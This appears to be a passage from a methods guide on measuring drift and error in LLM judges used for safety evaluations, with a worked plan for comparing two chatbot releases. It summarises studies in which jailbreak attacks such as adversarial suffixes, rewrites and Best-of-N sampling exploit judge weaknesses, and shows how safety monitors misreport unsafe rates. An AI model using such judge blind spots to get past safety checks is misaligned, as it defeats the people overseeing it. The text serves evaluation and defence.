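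The relabelling shows that the labelling process changed, but not which part of it changed. The judge depended on web search, so its search tool or the websites it visited may have changed while the model stayed the same. In a blind check, Naboulsi found that the recorded labels were correct for 86% of 71 early references and 73% of 30 middle ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the change did to the comparison between groups

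A judge that becomes stricter partway through a study biases a comparison if it labels one group mostly before the change and the other mostly after. Naboulsi mainly studied whether asking for citations makes models invent more of them. Among models trained further after pretraining, the request raised the share of answers with a fabricated reference from 34% to 74%. The mix of prompts was nearly the same before and after the judge's shift, so the shift added about equally to both figures and probably changed the difference by less than a percentage point.

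An even mix doesn't help if the judge became stricter with one group than with the other, which is the interaction from the crossed table. Naboulsi tested for it in three ways.

| Did the judge's labels for these groups shift differently | p-value |
|---|---|
| between prompts, across the three periods | 0.12 |
| between stages of model training, across the three periods | 0.83 |
| between prompts, according to how much checking the judge reported | 0.000025 |

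The small p-value came almost entirely from the prompt that allowed models to admit uncertainty. Naboulsi gives it less weight because the amount of checking depends partly on the reference, since an obscure work takes longer to find. The period doesn't depend on the reference in this way. But the result for prompts across periods was also unstable. Its p-value was 0.04 when the judge had processed only part of the data and rose to 0.12 in the full set. The relabelled sample also showed no clear difference between prompts, though it had only about 62 references per prompt in each period. Large distortions are unlikely, but these tests could have missed a modest one.

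Randomizing the order of the judge's items protects against much of this. If the judge had labelled all the answers to the plain prompt before those to the citation prompt, the shift towards "fabricated" would have looked like an effect of the prompt. In random order, the expected share of items labelled before any change in the judge is the same for every group, whenever the change happens. Randomizing also balances unrecorded characteristics, such as how hard each reference is to find.

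Random order would also have made the drift easier to detect. It makes the expected mix of items the same throughout the file, so a large trend in the labels has to come from the judge or its tools. Naboulsi had to compare the mix in each period on every recorded factor to reach that conclusion. Randomization doesn't correct the overall fabrication rate, though, or remove an interaction between the judge's change and the group.

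### When old anchors miss a change on new responses

Only a change in the judge's behaviour can alter its scores on frozen anchors. But a judge can also change in a way that affects its scores on new responses and not on the anchors. Suppose an update makes a judge harsher towards long answers that refuse at first and then discuss the request in general terms. If no anchor is like that, the anchor scores stay the same while the tested model's scores fall. Li's rule would then wrongly attribute the fall to the tested model, because it returns "system" whenever the quality alarm is triggered and no change is detected in the anchor scores.

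A few anchors on a topic may not be enough to detect a change in how the judge handles that topic. Li averages over all topics, so a drop of 0.25 on a tenth of the anchors appears as an average drop of 0.025. That is about the size of the smallest shifts in the real model replacement, where the method needed a large anchor set. Li acknowledges this weakness but assumes that a judge usually changes on all topics at once. Testing each topic separately would detect a change on one topic better, but would need more anchors.

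How serious this is depends on whether judges make different errors on different groups of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 human labels. Four open-weight models answered harmful requests under five kinds of attack, such as asking directly, adding a string of characters that weakens the model's refusals, or having another model rewrite the request. Four published safety judges then labelled the answers.

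On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time. For directly asked requests, one judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Only the model that wrote the answers differed. Changing the judges' cut-offs didn't solve the problem. On Llama's answers to one attack, the JailJudge model scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% of the time.

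These accuracies don't apply to ordinary responses. The people labelled only answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of those 6,642 answers as harmful. Clear refusals were therefore mostly missing, and StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless answer in the set. Other judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers their accuracy on this set. But the selection doesn't easily explain why one judge did so much better on Gemma's answers than on Llama's.

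Such differences can make a tested model look safer when it isn't, even if the judge never changes. The unsafe rate that a judge reports is

reported rate = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

where *u* is the true unsafe rate, *s* is the share of unsafe responses the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe responses it wrongly labels unsafe. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe in both the old and the new set, and *f* is 3% for both. If the judge catches 80% of the unsafe old responses, it reports 10.7%. If it catches only 60% of the unsafe new ones, it reports 8.7%. A crossed design would count that 2-point fall as a response effect. It is one, in the sense that the responses caused it, but the models are no safer.

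Attacks that make many attempts magnify small differences in *f*. Best-of-N, an attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, and evaluators usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. If every answer were harmless and the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the attack would appear to succeed on 63% of requests, assuming independent errors. If the error rate doubled to two in 10,000, the reported success rate would rise to 86%. A set of 200 harmless anchors would probably contain no false flags at either rate, so it would probably not reveal a change that adds 23 points to the reported success rate. In the study's main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

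Agreement among other judges is a poor substitute for human labels. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were still often wrong. On answers where the other three judges were all wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time. The study also provides ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate. These requests would be convenient anchors, but they could miss drift on harder requests.

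### Judges trained on older responses

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges trained on one generation of responses work on the next. They trained judges to pick which of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct. One group of answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the other came from newer or larger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained nine judges on each group, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

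Most judges were more accurate on the kind of answers they had trained on. All nine judges trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones, and eight of the nine trained on the newer answers did worse on the older ones. The newer answers may have been harder to judge, since a strong model's mistakes can be subtle, but that can't explain the lower accuracy on the older answers.

Replacing a judge trained on older answers with one trained on newer answers raised accuracy on the newer answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The new judges lost little accuracy on the older answers, and some improved. An evaluator who tested both judges only on anchors drawn from older answers could therefore wrongly conclude that the replacement made almost no difference.

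These judges compared mathematics answers and had a known correct answer to learn from, so the size of the effect may differ for safety labels. General-purpose judges that were not fine-tuned on a particular set of responses may also lose accuracy more slowly over time. The direction of the effect still agrees with the results for safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response.

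Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, even when the same models wrote the answers. If a provider trains a new judge on public benchmark questions that an evaluator also uses as anchors, the judge could improve on the anchors without improving on anything else. Keeping the anchors private reduces that risk, but measuring the judge's accuracy on the new responses still requires human labels for some of them.

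## Designing a safety evaluation that can measure drift

Suppose a company launches release A of a chatbot in March and release B in September, and an evaluator has to find out whether release B gives unsafe answers more often than release A. A hosted judge labels the answers, and by September the judge's provider offers a successor. The evaluator needs a complete plan before the judge labels its first answer, because they can run some of the labeling passes only in March.

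### The complete plan

The evaluator writes 1,500 prompts and saves one answer to each from release A in March and from release B in September. Both releases run with the same system prompt, temperature and serving software, so that a difference in setup doesn't look like a difference between releases. Nobody edits an answer after saving it. The evaluator picks 500 of release A's answers as a drift panel, which the judge labels several times in each month.

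| When | Judge | Items | Calls | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hosted judge | Release A's 1,500 answers, one pass | 1,500 | Unsafe rate at launch; finding borderline answers |
| March | Hosted judge | Drift panel, three passes | 1,500 | Rerun noise in March |
| September | Same hosted judge | Drift panel, three passes | 1,500 | Rerun noise in September; judge drift since March |
| September | Same hosted judge | Release A's other 1,000 answers and release B's 1,500, one pass | 2,500 | With the first panel pass, release A against release B |
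| September | Successor judge | Everything the old judge labels in September | 4,000 | Effect of replacing the judge |
| Both | Local judge | All answers saved so far, one pass | 4,500 | Control that no provider can change |

The evaluator compares the two releases using only September's labels, so drift since March can't affect the result. To check whether the judge drifted, the evaluator compares the panel's March and September labels and subtracts the rerun noise of both months. Both hosted judges label both releases in September, so the design is fully crossed.

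Three human annotators each label 200 of the panel answers in March, as anchors, and 200 of release B's answers in September. The September labels are included because anchors from release A could miss a change that affects only the newer answers. This makes 1,200 ratings, or 40 hours of work at two minutes per rating.

The 11,000 hosted calls are probably cheaper. Li puts the price of a strong judge at about 0.16 cents for a call with 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens, or about $17 for all the calls. A judge that writes a rationale costs more. Ayyagari spent about $33 on two pilot studies with some 3,700 judge calls, and at that rate the 11,000 calls would cost just under $100.

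### Judges, seeds and dates

If a local judge agrees with the human labels as well as the hosted judge does, it should be the main judge, because its weights can't drift. The evaluator needs hardware to run it, and turning on batch-invariant kernels makes the runs slower. The plan uses the local judge as a control. If it runs with those kernels and labels any of release A's answers differently in September, that suggests a change in the evaluator's own setup. The local judge also gives a second comparison of the two releases that provider updates can't affect.

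At temperature 0, one seed is enough. If the judge samples its output, the evaluator should give each of the three March passes a different seed and reuse those seeds in September. Pairing each March pass with each September pass gives nine pairs. The evaluator should calculate excess disagreement from the six pairs with different seeds, because passes within a month also have different seeds. The three pairs with a shared seed provide a more sensitive check, since an unchanged judge should repeat more of its labels when the seed is the same.

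The three panel passes in each month run on different days, so their disagreement includes ordinary variation in the provider's load. They run at the same hours in March and September. The evaluator also turns off response caching. Ayyagari suggests defeating caching by adding a meaningless string to each prompt, but *Jagged Judges* found that such strings change some judges' verdicts, so the provider's own setting is safer where one exists.

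Three passes are a compromise. Ayyagari proposes at least five for published leaderboards, and Weng and colleagues recommend six when individual item labels are the main interest.

The old and new judges can label the same answers only while the old one is available, so if the provider announces in June that it will withdraw the old judge, the evaluator should immediately have both label release A's answers. The new judge can still compare the two releases in September. A monthly panel pass takes 500 calls and narrows down when a change happened. For a company that monitors live traffic, Li's anchor-based monitor costs 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, or 21% in a setting that detects fewer changes.

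### Random or borderline items

Most answers in a random panel are clear-cut and provide little information about drift, so the evaluator can include more borderline answers and correct for the imbalance afterwards. In this example, an answer is borderline if the hosted and local judges gave it different labels on their first March passes. If 150 of the 1,500 answers qualify, the panel contains all 150 and a random 350 of the other 1,350.

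If two passes disagree on 48 of the borderline answers (32%) and seven of the others (2%), the flip rate on the panel is 11%. Borderline answers make up only a tenth of the full set, so the rate for the full set is

0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%

At these flip rates, enrichment lowers the standard error from 1.00 to 0.82 percentage points for a change in the unsafe rate between two single passes.

The same correction matters for published flip rates. Weng and colleagues' study used a 300-item sample from ASSEBench, a benchmark of AI agents' actions. Ambiguous items made up half of the sample but only about 10% of the benchmark. Naboulsi balanced the relabelled references across prompts and reweighted the results, which gave flip rates of 16.9% for the early period and 16.3% for the middle period. Each reference received only one new label, so these rates combine rerun noise with lasting change.

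Enrichment will select some answers that count as borderline only because the hosted judge happened to give them an unusual label on its first pass. Later passes will tend to reverse those labels, and the reversals would look like drift if the evaluator included the first pass in the March baseline. The plan therefore uses three further panel passes in March for the baseline.

### What a fixed budget buys

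The plan labels most answers once per judge in each month and only the panel repeatedly. The reason is a calculation that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies to tested models. For a judge labelling saved answers, it splits the variance of a label into data variance, from the choice of items, and rerun variance, from the judge's changing labels for the same item:

standard error of the unsafe rate = √[(data variance + rerun variance / passes) / items]

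At an unsafe rate of 10%, the total variance of a single label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The flip rate is twice the rerun variance, so a 5% flip rate means a rerun variance of 0.025. The remaining 0.065 is data variance. For randomly chosen items, the formula gives:

- 500 items, one pass: √(0.09 / 500) = 1.34 percentage points
- 500 items, three passes: √[(0.065 + 0.025 / 3) / 500] = 1.21 points
- 1,500 items, one pass: √(0.09 / 1,500) = 0.77 points

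The last two options both take 1,500 calls, but adding items reduces the standard error far more than repeating passes. Even an unlimited number of passes over 500 items would leave a standard error of 1.14 points.

The calculation changes when the items are fixed and the evaluator wants to know whether the judge has changed. The same answers appear in March and September, so the data variance cancels. What remains is

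standard error of the change = √[2 × rerun variance / (passes × items)]

| Items and passes | Unsafe rate on new items | Change on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one pass | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 500 items, two passes | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| 500 items, three passes | 1.21 | 0.58 |
| 1,500 items, one pass | 0.77 | 0.58 |

All values are in percentage points. The last column assumes the same number of passes in each month and no real change in the judge. Going from one pass to three lowers the standard error of the unsafe rate by 10% and that of the change by 42%.

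Labelling 1,500 items once each month gives the same standard error of 0.58 points, but a single pass can't measure the rerun noise that the evaluator has to subtract. It also can't average out a shift that affects a whole pass. If each pass shifts up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error rises to 1.5 points for one pass over 1,500 items and 1.0 for three passes over 500.

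Extra passes in September can't fully make up for missing ones in March. With a single March pass over 500 items, the standard error stays above 0.71 points however many passes the evaluator makes in September.

The plan uses pairing to compare the two releases. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. If this also holds for unsafe rates, the difference between the releases has a standard error of 0.77 points with 1,500 prompts, compared with 1.10 without pairing. The evaluator would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2.2 points. With 500 prompts, the rise would have to be 3.8 points for the same chance of detection.

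Any money left over is better spent on more prompts or more answers per prompt than on relabelling the same answers. In Wang's HumanEval example, which has 164 coding problems, pairing the two models' results by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowered the smallest significant difference between the models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### The order of the calls

In September, the evaluator's software shuffles both releases' answers together and alternates between the two hosted judges, so if a judge changes midweek, the change affects both releases about equally. The judge prompt doesn't reveal which release produced an answer.

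A simple shuffle can by chance place many of one release's answers early in the run, so the plan divides the judging into 12 blocks, four a day for three days. The judge labels each panel answer once a day, and the software divides each release's other answers evenly among the blocks.

The main experiment in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer one of two identical answers. It used 12 time blocks, and the team fixed the random assignment before the first call. An earlier experiment by the team had used a set order, so drift during the run could have explained its results. They repeated it in a balanced order, and all 816 valid verdicts were the same.

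### The record of each call

Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of model file, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving system, and say that changing any of them creates a new judge. The evaluator should therefore store all of these with every label.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Item number and a hash of the prompt and response | Confirms that the item is unchanged |
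| Full judge prompt, including label names and chat template | Allows an exact repeat |
| Weights hash (local), or requested name and reported snapshot (hosted) | Identifies the model |
| GPU type and engine, driver and library versions | Helps explain numerical differences on a local judge |
| Batch size, batch-invariant mode and caching | Shows whether other requests could affect the result |
| Temperature, seed and output limit | Allows the same decoding |
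| Timestamp, pass number and position in the order | Dates a change and reveals trends within a pass |
| Raw output, parser version, parse status and every retry | Separates a new verdict from a parsing error |

For a hosted judge, the engine, driver and batch fields will mostly be empty. Usami and colleagues could record a hash of the installed model file for two of their local judges, but for the hosted ones they had only the name the service reported.

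The record should also include the label names. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, rewording the prompt lowered kappa from at least 0.90 to about 0.7, and replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered it to about 0.56.

Raw output matters most when parsing fails. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict because they ran past the output limit. Requiring a fixed output structure with a verdict field cut this to almost zero. The way failures are counted can also change a result substantially. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash's excess flip rate was 7.6% when unreadable replies were left out and 26.6% when each was counted as a flip.

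Weng and colleagues allowed up to two retries after an unreadable reply. In one of their experiments, Usami and colleagues allowed no retries and logged each request before sending it, so they had a record of the request even if the reply was lost. An evaluator who allows retries should keep the failed attempts in the record, because a judge may fail more often on some kinds of answers than on others.

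### Decision rules set in advance

The evaluator writes down the rules before seeing any September labels. Zhang and Yang logged each amendment to their plan before looking at the results it affected. The thresholds below are examples, and the right margin depends on how much harm an unsafe answer can do.

| Check | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid data | Over 1% of replies are unreadable, or the reported model version changes during the passes | Withhold all claims that depend on that judge |
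| Judge drift | The 90% interval for the change on the panel extends beyond 2 points in either direction | Don't compare March's unsafe rate with September's |
| Release B passes | Under both hosted judges, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the rise is below 2 points | Pass |
| Release B fails | Under both hosted judges, the one-sided 95% lower limit for the rise is above zero | Block |
| Any other result | The judges disagree, or the data are inconclusive | Withhold the claim and ask people to label the disputed answers |

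A release passes only if there is evidence that any rise is small, because a small study could easily miss a large rise. With a standard error of 0.77 points, release B passes only if the measured rise is below about 0.7 points.

Suppose the old judge labels release A's answer safe and release B's unsafe on 75 prompts, and the reverse on 45. The unsafe rate then rises by 2.0 points from A to B, with a lower limit of 0.8, which supports blocking B. The successor judge's counts are 62 and 55, a rise of 0.5 points with an upper limit of 1.7, which supports passing it. Because the two judges support different decisions, the evaluator withholds the claim and has people label the prompts on which either judge found a difference between the releases.

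Disagreements like this may be common. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes a similar protocol for reviewing model updates. It compares the old and new models on a fixed set of safety prompts under a declared judge policy, applies an exact paired test and returns "release", "block" or "escalate". It also produces a short audit card that lists the paired counts and the assumptions about the judge.

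Han and colleagues tried 12 single-judge policies on each of ten pairs of models, and the test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Switching to a different paired test changed the result in only one of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered much more. Depending on the pair, anywhere from none to 11 of the 12 policies rejected the update. The 56 rejections must therefore come from at least six pairs, and the judges disagreed on all of those pairs.

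In SURE, five annotators also labeled 300 cases, and their labels exposed judge policies that were stable but uninformative. The results show that a release decision can depend heavily on the judge. They don't establish that SURE's decisions prevent harm after release, or that SURE can detect a judge that drifts between two reviews.

The rules also need to cover individual categories of harm. In a test on 485 items, one judge passed Usami and colleagues' overall thresholds. But in the category that tested following precise instructions, it chose the correct answer in only 58 of 154 calls under the stricter of two prompts. A safety evaluation that checks only overall results could similarly miss a rise in self-harm answers. The evaluator should choose the important categories in advance and include enough prompts in each, since 50 prompts are too few to support a 2-point margin.

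Declining to certify a judge doesn't mean it is faulty. Usami and colleagues required a judge to prefer one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time. One judge did so on two of 102 pairs, or 2%, but they did not certify it because the upper limit on that rate was 6%. More pairs might have shown whether the rate was below 5%.

### Testing a judge before using it

Before the first pass in March, the evaluator should test whether the hosted judge can label responses reliably, and do the same for its successor in September. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research organisation RAND that builds such tests. The library rewrites some responses so that the correct label changes. It reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens others without changing their meaning, so their labels should stay the same. It can also send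 the judge exact duplicates to measure rerun stability.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected label to 72% of paraphrased responses on average, but only 50% to 62% of responses with changes in spacing or indentation. On FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety, the judges were less reliable on paraphrased responses than on responses with layout changes. When the library rewrote FORTRESS responses to reverse the correct label, the judges gave the new label only half the time.

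These figures are rough because the tests on each of these two benchmarks started from only ten items. They also measure agreement with an expected label, even in the test that uses exact duplicates. A judge that gave every copy the same wrong label would score zero, so the HarmBench scores of 38% to 85% on that test aren't rerun agreement rates. The library can reveal specific weaknesses in a judge, but Dev and colleagues did not use it to compare the same judge on two different dates.

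An evaluator can run the library on a hundred or more of their own saved answers and reject a judge that misses more than, say, a fifth of the answers the library rewrote to be unsafe. People should check the rewritten answers first, because when the library inserted violations into 16 records of AI agents' actions, reviewers had to edit 14 of them.
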